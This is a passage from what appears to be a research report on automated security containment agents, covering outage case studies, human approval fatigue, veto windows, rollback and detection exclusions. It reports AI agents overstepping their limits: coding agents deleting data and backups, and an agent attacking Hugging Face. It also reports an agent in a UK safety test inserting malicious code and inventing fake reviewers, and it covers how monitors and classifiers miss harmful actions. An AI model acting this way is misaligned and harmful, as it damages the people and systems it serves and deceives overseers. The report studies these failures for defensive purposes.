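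After the suspension was undone, Railway's machines at Google were still stopped and their disks inaccessible, so staff had to restore disks, machines and network connections one after another. Customers' programs on AWS and on Railway's own hardware had kept running, but Railway directed traffic to them from a system at Google, and they too became unreachable when its saved routes expired, according to daily.dev. Webhosting.today (2026) describes the outage as lasting about eight hours, but puts full recovery at 07:58 the next morning, 9 hours and 48 minutes after the first failures.

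InfoQ (2026) noted that Google had published no explanation, and that Railway knew only that the same action had affected many accounts. Google's software may have been looking for intruders, fraud or something else, so it's uncertain whether this was containment in the strict sense. Either way, the software cut off Railway, a legitimate customer, by mistake.

Microsoft's login service, Entra ID, wrongly locked out users at many organisations in April 2025. Microsoft had found that it was storing some users' login tokens in its internal logs, and it cancelled the tokens as a precaution. The cancellation also generated false alerts that the users' credentials might have leaked, which led to automatic blocks. *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025), published by Office 365 for IT Pros, quotes this explanation from Microsoft's statement to customers. The article reports that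 the software behind the alerts appeared in the writer's organisation at 05:00:42 UTC on Saturday 19 April and acted on his account at 05:01. He suspected a false positive but changed his password anyway, which is the easiest way to remove the block.

Microsoft's statement dates the alerts to a five-hour period on the Sunday, a day later than the author's records do, and doesn't give the number of affected accounts. Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts* reports that some of the affected accounts don't use passwords, which made a leak an unlikely explanation.

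A year later, on 30 April 2026, an update caused Microsoft Defender to mistake two root certificates from the company DigiCert for malicious software. Windows uses root certificates to decide which websites and programs to trust. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates* reports that Defender quarantined the two certificates, deleting them from the trusted list on affected machines. *Microsoft Defender mistakenly flags DigiCert Root Certificates as malware*, a notice from Azerbaijan's government security response team, warned that this could disrupt secure connections and checks on signed software.

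Microsoft corrected the detection rule. Hanspal (2026), in *Microsoft Defender Incorrectly Flagged DigiCert Root Certificates as Malware*, told DigiCert's customers that updating Defender should restore the certificates automatically. Repair was easier than in the CrowdStrike case because the machines still worked and could receive the correction the same way they had received the faulty rule.

### Fast damage and slow repair

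| Case | How fast the error spread | When people understood it | How long recovery took |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | To machines online during a 78-minute period | Within 78 minutes, when CrowdStrike withdrew the file | Nearly 6 days for 97% of all sensors, nearly 11 for 99% |
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | Worldwide within seconds | 10 minutes | Up to 2 hours 40 minutes in the slowest region |
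| AWS, October 2025 | Immediately for new connections in one region | 50 minutes | Under 3 hours for the database, 14 hours 32 minutes in all |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | 9 seconds | Not published | 30 hours |
| Railway, May 2026 | Exact time unclear | 9 minutes after the first failures | 9 hours 48 minutes |
| Entra ID, April 2025 | Over about 5 hours | Not published | Not published; users could reset their passwords |
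| Defender, April 2026 | Not published | Not published | Not published; a later update restored the certificates |

Finding the cause took about 6% of the total time at Google and AWS, and about 2% at Railway, so a faster diagnosis would have saved little time. Repair was slow because the errors had spread through working systems and damaged the ones needed for the repairs. CrowdStrike's fix worked only on machines that could start, and the recovery of Google's Service Control needed a database that Service Control's own restarts had overloaded. At PocketOS, a single request deleted both the data and its backups.

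Apart from the agents that broke into Hugging Face, AI agents chose the harmful action only at PocketOS and Replit, and both of those were coding agents. The cases closest to containment are Railway, Entra ID, Defender and AWS's health checks, and no published account attributes any of them to an AI agent. So none of the cases is an example of an AI security agent wrongly containing a legitimate system.

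### What carries over to security agents

Containment requires wide permissions, so the control plane will carry out a security agent's mistakes as readily as its correct decisions. The PocketOS agent got its permissions by accident, from a token that gave more access than the token's purpose required. A containment agent that can read other programs' credentials could exceed its intended authority in the same way.

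Security vendors are also under pressure to skip tests, because attackers can strike while an update is still being released in stages. The update that caused the CrowdStrike crash went out through the faster channel the company kept for detection rules. A vendor sending new instructions to thousands of containment agents during an attack would have the same reason to hurry.

A fault in shared software can affect many organizations at once. Customers of the same product use the same detection rules, so a bad rule can isolate legitimate machines at all of them, much as Defender removed the same two certificates from many machines. Agents from different vendors may also depend on the same language model. On 27 February 2026, a faulty configuration change disrupted a safety filter that serves all of Google's Gemini models. An alert reached engineers after 17 minutes, and requests to the models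 failed more often than usual for 1 hour and 58 minutes, according to Google Cloud (2026). SOCs whose agents relied on those models could have lost some triage at the same time.

A failure much like the AWS one could also happen during containment. Suppose an agent checks that the retailer's checkout doesn't use a key, then spends several minutes planning its response. If an engineer gives the checkout that key in the meantime, the agent will disable the key based on a check that was correct when it ran but is now out of date. The agent that Gao and colleagues tested planned for 20 minutes, which would leave plenty of time for such a change.

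Other features of these outages are less applicable to security agents. CrowdStrike's and Google's programs crashed on malformed data and weren't judging anyone's behaviour. An agent that judges each case on its own evidence would usually make scattered mistakes instead of failing everywhere at once, unless a shared fault or an attacker biased many decisions in the same direction. Most agents can also affect only one company's systems, while a cloud provider's control plane serves all its customers.

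Scattered mistakes may be harder to notice than widespread ones. Google's engineers were at work within two minutes because requests were failing worldwide. If an agent wrongly disables three accounts on a Sunday, the record may look like a successful defence until their owners complain. Isolation is often easier to reverse than a crash or a deletion, but Railway's overnight outage shows that restoring access does not always restore service.

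We can't calculate a failure rate from these cases, because companies rarely publish their successful automatic actions. AWS's software keeps hundreds of thousands of DNS records up to date for services like DynamoDB, but incident reports cover only its failures. Google hasn't said how many accounts it suspends automatically or how many of those suspensions are justified. Small failures are missing too, since a company that wrongly isolates one laptop has little reason to report it. The published cases are mostly large failures, so they're better evidence of how much damage a mistake can do than of how often mistakes happen.

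## Can people supervise agents that act in seconds?

Hugging Face's investigators recovered 17,600 actions that the intruding agents took over 107 hours and 46 minutes, or about 2.7 a minute. A reviewer who needs 30 seconds to judge an action can handle two a minute. If she had worked without sleep throughout that period, she would still have had about 4,700 actions to review, which would take another 39 hours.

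A defending agent that investigated at the pace of the Hugging Face intruder would take as many steps, and a company that wanted a person to approve each one would need to review them as fast as the agent took them.

A reviewer's workload depends on what they have to approve. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces a summary in which the investigators sorted the actions into about 6,280 clusters. The table assumes 30 seconds per item and uses noze's count for the busiest day.

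| What the reviewer judges | Items | Items per minute | Hours of review | Reviewers needed at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action in the campaign | 17,600 | 2.7 | 147 | 2 |
| Every action on Saturday | 7,677 | 5.3 | 64 | 3 |
| Every cluster in the campaign | 6,280 | 1.0 | 52 | 1 |

One reviewer could keep up with the clusters if judging a cluster took no longer than judging a single action. That is doubtful, because the average cluster contains almost three actions.

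Even reviewers who keep up on average cause delays, because requests come in bursts. If requests arrive at random and review times vary randomly (exponentially) around an average of s, a request waits on average

W = s × u/(1 − u)

before a single reviewer gets to it, where u is the share of her time that she is busy. With 30-second reviews, the wait is 30 seconds if she is busy half the time and 4.5 minutes if she is busy 90% of the time. An agent that needed ten approvals in a row from the busier reviewer would take 50 minutes, and the average intruder breaks out in 29. A SOC can shorten the wait by paying reviewers to be idle much of the time. Otherwise the reviewers can shorten it themselves by reading less carefully, and approval becomes a formality.

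Approving only the containment actions is far less work. In Canale's simulation, the software took 16 a day, which a person could review in 80 minutes at five minutes each. But the actions can come at any hour, so someone has to be ready around the clock to make a decision every hour and a half on average.

### Watching a machine that is usually right

Waiting for rare decisions is hard to do well. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in factories and power plants, where computers had taken over routine control and operators were supposed to step in when something went wrong. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even a highly motivated person can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can monitor the process instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Some plants made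 operators write down readings to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Her second objection applies even to an attentive operator. A company installs the computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so the operator can't check its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable. If the operator has to check the details, the computer must work at a pace and by a method that a person can follow, and the company may lose the advantage it bought the computer for.

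Taking over from the computer is also difficult. Operators of manually controlled plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. When a SOC wakes an engineer at three in the morning, she doesn't have that time and makes her first decisions with very little information.

Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown when it is simple and cheap, and manual shutdown when the process can safely run for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. For failures that develop within seconds, she argued that the plant needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, and that engineers shouldn't build the plant if they can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. Isolating a laptop is close to her first case. Cutting off a production database is harder to place, because shutting it down is expensive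 and leaving it running is not always safe.

Operators also lose skill when they stop practising. Bainbridge noted that people remember what they use often, and that they learn how a process behaves only by acting on it and seeing the result. She reported a concern that the first automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that later operators would never acquire those skills.

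Something similar could happen in a SOC, where junior analysts learn what normal activity looks like by triaging alerts. The security vendor Arctic Wolf says in a press release on ITWeb that its agents resolve 22,000 investigations a week, many with no human intervention. That leaves fewer cases for beginners to learn from, although seeing the same kind of harmless alert again and again probably teaches them little. Bainbridge's evidence comes from process operators, so it can't show how fast analysts lose their skills, or which ones. Her remedies are easier to apply to a SOC. She suggested a short period of hands-on control in each shift, or practice on a simulator. A SOC could set aside some alerts for analysts to judge without seeing the software's verdict. She also expected the most reliable systems to need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice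 on the job.

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion and ignore information that contradicts it, even when that information is correct. It can mislead an alert, well-trained analyst. Suppose an agent labels the retailer's programmer an intruder, and the analyst finds a note saying he is repairing an outage. If she assumes the agent has already taken the note into account, she will approve the containment.

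Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, argue that automation changes people's work rather than merely replacing it. They divide a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A company can automate each stage to a different degree. Many SOCs automate the first two stages and leave the choice to a person. That person chooses from evidence the software selected, so their approval may not catch an error in the analysis. They could repeat the search, but that would use up the time the software saved. Bainbridge cites a study in which operators performed worse with computer assistance because they made the decisions anyway and also had to check the computer.

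### What people do with approval requests

Some of the best recent figures on how people approve agents' actions come from programming. Claude Code, an agent from the AI company Anthropic, used to ask for permission by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the requests.

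Most of the requests were probably harmless, so that rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. How people respond to a dangerous request is a better test. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. A classifier, a program that sorts commands into safe and unsafe, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% once they had seen 50 or more requests.

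The testers would also have been a poor backup for the classifier. The classifier allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and testers refused only six of those. If their errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have refused about 16. Having a person also review each command would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and wants it to run for longer without interruption, so it had a reason to welcome this result. The testers were not protecting their own systems and may have cared less than an owner would. The published comparison also omits how often the classifier blocked harmless commands, and any filter can stop more attacks by blocking more commands overall. A security analyst, unlike a programmer, expects some requests to be dangerous, so 13.6% is not an estimate of how analysts would perform. The decline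 over a session is more worrying for a SOC, because analysts also judge many similar cases in a row.

Anthropic found a smaller gap in real use. Among sessions that its safety software had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in the new automatic mode. A model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so the difference may partly reflect differences between the users who chose each mode.

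People were much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presented for approval. Some rejections may have been a matter of taste, but the rate suggests that people still use their judgement when approval requests are rare and cover a whole piece of work.

### The argument at RSAC 2026

Security executives disagreed about human approval at the RSAC security conference in March 2026. IT Brew quotes Francis deSouza, who runs security products at Google Cloud, as saying that for many defensive processes a human in the loop is "just too slow when you have an agentic attack." He has a commercial interest in this view, because he sells products that would replace the human approver. He is right about the Amazon intrusion, but the slower one at Hugging Face left ample time for a phone call, so not every attack by agents is too fast for a person. Whether to require approval before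 the first containment is also a separate question from whether to require it before a week of repairs.

Emma Smith, the security chief of the telecoms company Vodafone, cited scale in explaining why her company relies least on controls that depend on human behaviour and prefers technical ones "that we can prove over time". Scale is a good reason not to have people approve every step or close every alert, but it hardly rules out having them approve 16 containments a day. Her point about proof is stronger, because a company can test software on thousands of recorded cases, but it can also test its reviewers, as Anthropic did.

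PayPal has already dropped human-led defence in some high-confidence cases. IT Brew's report of what the company told the audience doesn't identify those cases or include how often the software errs in them. The example shows that a large payments company considers the risk acceptable, but other companies can't use it to judge whether they should.

Erez Yalon, who leads research at the security company Checkmarx, told IT Brew that many organisations lack the maturity to expand even their human staff, so he finds it hard to imagine them removing people altogether. A company that doesn't know which programs use a key can't tell an agent when to disable it. But such a company may also have nobody awake at night to approve anything, so a few narrow automatic actions, such as isolating an office laptop, could be safer than an approval queue that no one reads until morning.

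David Boda, security chief at the British building society Nationwide, wouldn't let an agent lead its defence today. He considers it part of his job to make that possible in future, because organised crime will adopt the technology. Faster criminals increase the damage from waiting, so a company needs less confidence before it acts, but they don't make its agent more accurate. Boda's position is compatible with PayPal's, since a company can automate a few clear-cut cases without letting an agent lead.

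### Supervising without approving each action

The consultancy Thoughtworks argues that someone who reviews ten outputs a day can read them closely and challenge them, while someone who faces 100,000 approves whatever arrives. It recommends that people set the policy for autonomous systems and review the outcomes weekly or monthly. For example, a person can decide once, without time pressure, that software may isolate office laptops but never the payment system. Controls outside the model then enforce that limit.

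People can write careless policies too. Anthropic found that about half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without approval. About 43% had a rule that allowed any program in a language such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything. They probably wrote these rules to stop the interruptions. A SOC under pressure could likewise exempt whatever causes the most approval requests.

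A veto window gives a person a limited time to stop an action before the software goes ahead. It is the sixth of the ten levels of automation that Parasuraman and colleagues list, between asking for approval and acting first and reporting afterwards. Its value depends on whether anybody is watching. Take the earlier example, with breakout times that average 29 minutes, a breakout that costs $500,000 and an alert with a 90% chance of being real. The chance that the intruder moves during a two-minute window is 1 − e^(−2/29), or 6.7%, so the window costs about $30,000 on average (0.9 × 0.067 × $500,000). If v is the chance that the analyst vetoes a mistaken containment in time, and wrongly cutting off the database costs $2 million, the window saves

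0.1 × v × $2,000,000 = $200,000v

The window is therefore worth having for the database if v is above 15%, assuming the analyst never vetoes a correct containment. For a laptop whose wrongful isolation costs $20,000, the window could save at most $2,000 and is never worth the delay. If the analyst is asleep, v is zero and the window only helps the intruder. A SOC can't assume that v is even 15%, given how few of Anthropic's testers refused a plainly dangerous command.

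Reviewing a sample of investigations can reveal patterns of error, but it doesn't stop individual mistakes. At ten minutes each, reviewing all 22,000 of Arctic Wolf's weekly investigations would take about 92 full-time analysts. Suppose 2% of the results are wrong. A random sample of 150 has a 95% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.98^150), and one analyst could read it in 25 hours. The sample size needed hardly grows with the workload, so sampling is the way to learn that something is going wrong that takes the least analyst time. But the sample would contain only about three of the week's 440 errors, and the analyst has to recognise them. A SOC can improve its odds of catching the most serious mistakes by sampling more heavily where they could occur, for example among dismissed alerts about administrators.

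A second system can check every action before it happens, as Claude Code's classifier does. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking its user for approval, so the person sees mainly the difficult sessions. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier with artificial examples of harmful behaviour. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after improvements. Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

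Containment actions would be harder for such a checker to judge. Deleting a company's files looks dangerous, but disabling a key is routine for a security agent, and the harm depends on whether the checkout uses that key. The second system needs to look this up itself, because if it reads only the first agent's explanation, it is in the same position as the analyst who approves from a summary.

### Understanding many agents afterwards

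Reviewing outcomes later works only if people can work out what happened. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, tried to do this for the Hugging Face attack, with two METR employees and one from Redwood spending six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators had some 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' reasoning and actions, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a piece of text, on average slightly shorter than a word). Even if the transcripts averaged only a million tokens, one person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 working years to read them all.

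The investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One agent left out a large amount of data when it prepared a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about, and METR worries that this made some summaries too charitable. The agents' work was hard to check because a single message made little sense without a great deal of context.

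Cooperation between agents also made supervision harder. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that traced back to one coordinating agent, often through other agents. The reason for an action could therefore be in a message that a different agent had written hours earlier. A reviewer who approved each agent's actions separately could find every step reasonable and still miss what the group was doing.

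METR says it is less confident in this account than in accounts of simpler incidents, but that the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI. A SOC would have an easier task in some ways, because it chooses how many agents to run and can require each one to record which alert and which instruction led to every action. But it would lack METR's resources, which included about $400,000 worth of computing credits.

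### A maintainer who refused

Human review did work in a British case from the same month. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing how well AI models could attack simulated networks. It had given them internet access and switched off some of their safeguards. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that in 10 of 122 runs an agent acted against real people or organisations without being told to. In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to vouch for it. According to The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests*, one claimed to have reviewed the code and another thanked the first for the independent review. The project's maintainer, whose approval was needed, recognised the code as malicious and rejected it.

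The conditions favoured the maintainer. The episode lasted 34.5 hours, by The Decoder's account, so the maintainer did not have to decide in seconds, and had to judge only one change to a familiar project. Most importantly, nothing would happen without approval, and refusing would do almost no harm. An analyst who refuses a containment, by contrast, leaves a possible intruder in the system. The case is therefore a good argument for requiring human approval of changes that can wait, such as a new exemption from monitoring or wider permissions for an agent, but a much weaker one for requiring it for urgent containment.

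It is also a single success, and AISI warns that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, which might not stop a more capable agent. AISI's general security monitoring detected the agents up to three days after the behaviour began, and only when data left through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff then stopped every run within an hour. AISI is now introducing monitoring that can block an action while a test is running.

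In a release on ITWeb, Arctic Wolf concludes that a person in the right place stopped the worst outcome in this case, in the Hugging Face attack and in a similar case disclosed by Anthropic. That fits the maintainer, but it fits Hugging Face less well, because the agents there had held administrator rights for most of a weekend before people cut them off.

### What the rules require

No general rule requires a company to have a person approve each containment. South Africa's King V code on corporate governance, which covers financial years from 1 January 2026, recommends that boards make AI subject to human oversight and override in proportion to the risk, but the code is voluntary, according to ITWeb. In the United States, NIST published a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) in December 2025. The profile applies NIST's voluntary Cybersecurity Framework to AI, including AI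 used for defence, and creates no legal duty. Guidance from CISA, the American government's civilian cybersecurity agency, is also advisory for private companies, though the agency can issue binding directives to federal civilian bodies.

The European Union's AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk. Once the rules for these systems apply, Article 14 will require developers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override or reverse its output, and stop it. Oversight measures must suit the risk and the system's degree of autonomy. Two people must confirm certain biometric identifications before anyone acts on them, but Article 14 does not require this for other decisions. Software that contains intruders automatically could therefore comply, as long as someone can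 intervene in practice.

Much containment software may not be high-risk under the Act. The Act's high-risk list includes safety components of critical digital infrastructure, but according to Recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. That takes purely defensive tools out of this category, even if they protect a large cloud provider. However, a recital guides the reading of the law and is not a general exemption. A product that also helped an employer monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour could still be high-risk under the Act's separate heading for employment.

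## How can a wrong action be caught and reversed?

A person can override containment software only if someone notices the mistake and the action can still be undone. Suppose an engineer has set the retailer's payment service to copy its records to a new backup provider, starting at 01:50. The retailer's security agent detects a large transfer of card data to an unfamiliar address and classifies it as theft. At 02:00 the agent submits a request to block all traffic to and from the payment service.

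### Before the service goes offline

A fixed policy outside the model checks each requested action before it is carried out. Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior (2026) built such a policy in *PocketAgents* for agents that investigate attacks. The agent can't act on the network directly, so it submits a report. Ordinary software carries out the requested action only if the report has the required fields and the action is on that agent's list of allowed actions. The design also requires the target to appear in the records the agent read, but so far the researchers have checked this only after each run.

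The retailer's request would pass all three checks if the list included isolating a service. The policy catches forbidden or garbled actions, but it misses an allowed action against the wrong target unless someone has written down that the payment service is off limits. Slankamenac told IT-Online that when an action needs a person's consent, the workflow itself should block the action without it.

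Barbieri and colleagues tested two agents on a small emulated company network against a simulated attack modelled on DarkSide, the ransomware used against the American fuel company Colonial Pipeline. In 13 of 18 trials, the agent blocked the attacker's connection 26 to 76 seconds after receiving its first instructions, and the attacker got no further than one machine. In the other five, the attacker infected seven machines and stole four files. In one of those five trials, the agent decided that there was no attack. In the other four, the agent's final answer didn't contain a valid report, although in one of them it had produced eight reports earlier. A strict policy can therefore let a real attack continue because of a formatting error, so a rejected report should at least alert an analyst.

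Every trial contained an attack, so the experiment can't show how often the agents would block something legitimate, such as the retailer's backup. The researchers also didn't run the same agents without the policy, so its effect on the results is unknown.

The next safeguard is a dry run, which tests a command without carrying it out. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) instructs its agents, which repair cloud failures, to do this whenever they can. A dry run catches errors such as a misspelt name, but it would not catch the command to isolate the payment service, because that command is valid. It would be more informative to replay recorded traffic against the proposed block, as Microsoft's vulnerability shielding does with 90 days of activity. The replay would show that the block cuts off every purchase, though it could miss a connection that the company uses once a year.

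Limiting how many systems the agent may touch per minute helps when a mistake spreads across many systems, but not here, because the agent is touching only one. In the earlier example of 5,000 wrongly isolated laptops, if the limit were five a minute and an engineer stopped the software after 20 minutes, only 100 laptops would be isolated, and the cost would be $2 million instead of $100 million. But under the same limit, isolating 200 machines with real ransomware would take 40 minutes. A company could instead limit the share of customer requests that the agent may interrupt, which would also protect the payment service.

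*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* describes a similar safeguard, in which software around the agent checks that stated service conditions hold before an action goes ahead. The retailer could have set a condition that customers can always pay, but it did not, so the request passes and the payment service goes offline.

### After the service goes offline

A health check now compares the system with its state before the action. Chen and colleagues use this measure:

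severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service commitments + w₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights (w₁, w₂ and w₃) reflect how much each problem matters. STRATUS keeps a change if severity is no higher than before, and otherwise undoes it. At 02:00 the retailer has one alert, about the transfer. By 02:01 the transfer has stopped, so the alert has cleared. But customers can't pay, which breaks one service commitment. With equal weights, severity is 1 both times and the block stays. If a broken commitment counts double, severity rises from 1 to 2 and the software removes the block.

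Removing the block would be correct here, but the health check results would be the same if a thief really were copying the card data, and the software would then reconnect the thief. STRATUS repairs faults, so a change that breaks a service has failed, whereas containment often breaks a service on purpose. A failed health check after containment shows what the action disrupted, not whether it was wrong, so it is a better reason to wake an engineer or try a narrower block than to undo everything.

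The check also has to test whether the service actually works. According to *Incident-Arena* (2026), a benchmark for agents that repair systems, the older benchmark AIOpsLab counts a repair as successful if every service is up afterwards, and ITBench does so if the alert clears. The isolated payment service could pass both tests, because its program is still running and the alert has gone. *Incident-Arena* checks some repairs while traffic is flowing, using software without a language model. The retailer could similarly send a test purchase every minute, since real purchases at two in the morning may be too rare to reveal the problem quickly.

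If the block expires at 02:15 unless somebody renews it, a mistaken block stops sales for at most 15 minutes. Deciding who may renew it is difficult. An agent that reads the same evidence again will probably reach the same conclusion, as Canale's model did when he repeated a run. If only a person can renew the block and nobody is awake, a real thief gets back in at 02:15. One compromise is to replace the full block when it expires with a narrower one that stops only the transfer to the new address. Barbieri and colleagues' system doesn't yet support blocks with a time limit.

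Automatic rollback can restore the service sooner. Before each change, STRATUS saves the state of whatever the change will affect and adds it to a stack. To undo a repair, it works down the stack, reversing the latest change first because later changes may depend on earlier ones. It rejects any action it can't undo, or replaces it with one it can, such as moving a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it.

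Chen and colleagues tested the value of undoing on the 13 repair problems in AIOpsLab, with GPT-4o as the model:

| What the agents did after a failed repair | Problems solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 2 of 13 | 73 seconds |
| Tried again without undoing the failed repair | 3 of 13 | 20 minutes |
| Undid the failed repair, then tried again | 9 of 13 | 14 minutes |

Retrying helped little unless the agents first cleaned up after the failed attempt. This gives some support to Computer Weekly's otherwise unsupported claim that quick rollback is what makes automation viable at scale. But the finding comes from only 13 problems in emulated cloud systems, which differ greatly from production systems. STRATUS also solved nine of 18 problems in ITBench, helped by a quirk of the test. In eight problems, restarting the failed parts removed the fault that the testers had introduced,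 and Chen and colleagues concede that this may not work in reality. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud reliability, found that the evidence for such practices, including rollback of agents' actions, comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

STRATUS comes with a proof that severity never ends up above its starting level, but the proof covers only the state after each attempt. In one of the paper's examples, severity rises from 15 to 30 during a bad repair before the undo brings it back to 15. The paper calls the values in between hidden because other agents don't see them, but customers would. The proof also assumes that undoing restores the earlier state exactly, which the paper describes as hard to achieve.

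The last safeguard is a person who can switch the agent off. The switch has to work even when the agent has cut off part of the network, and the agent must not have permission to disable it. The person also needs a separate way to lift existing blocks, because stopping the agent at 02:20 would leave the payment service isolated. Microsoft requires a support case to turn off attack disruption entirely, which is little help in the middle of the night.

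### Why removing the block is not enough

Suppose the engineer lifts the block at 02:20. Customers who gave up and bought elsewhere don't come back. Some payments were also in progress when the block began. If the bank charged a customer but its confirmation never reached the shop, the shop has no record of the payment, and trying again may charge the customer twice.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on this fault in a simulated environment. Two small Llama models completed 84% of the tasks when nothing went wrong. In matching trials, the testers withheld confirmation of a request that had succeeded, and the agents recovered correctly in only 47% of the cases they could otherwise complete. Agents that tried again duplicated an action in 53% of trials, with rates of 60% for subscription renewals and 35% for wire transfers. The testers caused the fault in each of these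 trials, so the figures don't show how often duplicates occur in normal operation.

An idempotency key, a label that lets the receiving system recognise a repeated request, eliminated the duplicates in both payment tasks. But the receiving system used the keys in only three of the 12 tasks, and duplicates still occurred in 45% of all trials with keys. The retailer's protection against double charges therefore depends partly on whether its bank uses the keys.

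Sah and colleagues divide effects into reversible, compensatable and irreversible. The retailer can reverse a network rule and compensate a double-charged customer with a refund, but it can't recover a deleted container's memory.

Other systems will also have reacted during those 20 minutes. The warehouse software may have cancelled unpaid orders and sold the stock to somebody else. When the payment service returns, the waiting requests may all arrive at once and overload it, much as the restarting programs overloaded a database in Google's outage. Rollback can also cause damage if it restores old settings. If an engineer fixed an unrelated network fault at 02:10, restoring the settings from 02:00 would remove the fix.

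### Systems that undo each other's work

STRATUS avoids conflicts between its own agents by letting only one at a time change anything. This rule doesn't apply to engineers or other software. Many cloud platforms, including Kubernetes, keep a record of how the system should be set up and automatically correct any departure from it. If the record says that the payment service accepts traffic, the platform may treat the security agent's block as a fault and remove it.

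Suppose the correcting software runs every three minutes, and the agent notices the restored connection and blocks it again after one minute. The payment service is then available for one minute in every three, and each program reverses the other 20 times an hour. Each program logs its own changes as successful corrections. If the service really were compromised, the intruder would have 20 minutes of access every hour. The programs conflict because they have opposite goals, so making them take turns would not help, as they already act one after the other.

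The retailer could solve this by having the agent write the block into the record that the correcting software follows. Both programs would then enforce the same state, and an engineer could see who had changed it and why. As a backup, either program could stop and call a person after its change has been reversed twice. Somebody has to decide beforehand whether the connection stays open or closed until that person responds.

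### An agent that corrects itself

An agent can also watch for its own mistakes. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) gives an agent rules with three parts: the tool that triggers a check, a description of what counts as an incident, and instructions for fixing it. A rule for the retailer might run whenever the agent blocks traffic, check whether customers can still pay, and restore the connection if they can't. After an incident, the agent abandons its task and writes a new rule to block similar plans.

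Xiao and colleagues tested AIR on agents that wrote code, performed household tasks in a simulation and used a web browser, all with GPT-5 as the model. The agents detected more than 90% of incidents, and their success rates for remedying incidents and preventing a recurrence were also above 90%. However, the remediation rate excludes incidents that nobody could reverse, which made up 18 of the 25 types in the coding test. People also wrote the rules for these tests from the benchmarks' own descriptions of the risks. When a model wrote the rules, the agents detected between 85% and 96% of incidents.

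The agents raised no false alarms in 85 safe tasks, though the true rate could be as high as about 3.5%. On average, checking for an incident took 7 to 12 seconds, and fixing it took another 11 to 26. None of the tests involved a working company or a security agent containing an intruder. AIR also relies on the agent to judge the result of its own action, so an agent that has mistaken a backup for theft may decide that the lost payments are justified.

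A further risk is that the new rule could help an attacker. After the mistake at 02:00, the agent might write a rule against ever isolating the payment service, which would benefit a thief who later broke into it. People who maintain detection rules do something similar when they add exclusions for harmless activity. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and U, 2026) examined nine years of changes to Sigma, a public collection of detection rules, and found that maintainers had added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrawn them 304 times. It estimated that 87% of exclusions were still in force after three years.

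Many of these exclusions were also easy to exploit, since 64% of those that named a file or its location would exempt a program without special permissions from detection if its author chose the right filename. Maintainers were no quicker to remove an exclusion when it applied to the collection's only rule against a technique. The study covers a shared public collection, so a company that reviews its own exclusions may do better. But it is hard to know when a review is needed, because an exclusion suppresses the alert that might have shown it was a mistake.

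Automatic tuning can have the same effect. Canale had software learn which rules fired on ordinary activity during a trial period and silence them there. This reduced false alerts, but he reports that it also cut the detection rate for new types of attack by two thirds.

### Errors that the records hide

The retailer will learn of its mistake with the payment service because the shop stopped working. Most mistakes are less visible. If the software disables an account, nobody finds out what the account would have done next, and if it closes an alert, analysts rarely look at the case again. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates it with bail. When a judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody can observe whether the defendant would have committed a crime or returned to court if released, so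 a program that learns from past cases has no outcome for the people who were detained.

A SOC's statistics can miss many of the software's errors. Suppose software disables 100 accounts in a year and closes 20,000 alerts without review. Twelve of the accounts are harmless, but only five owners complain, because the other seven accounts run forgotten programs. Forty of the closed alerts are real attacks, and the company later discovers only two of them.

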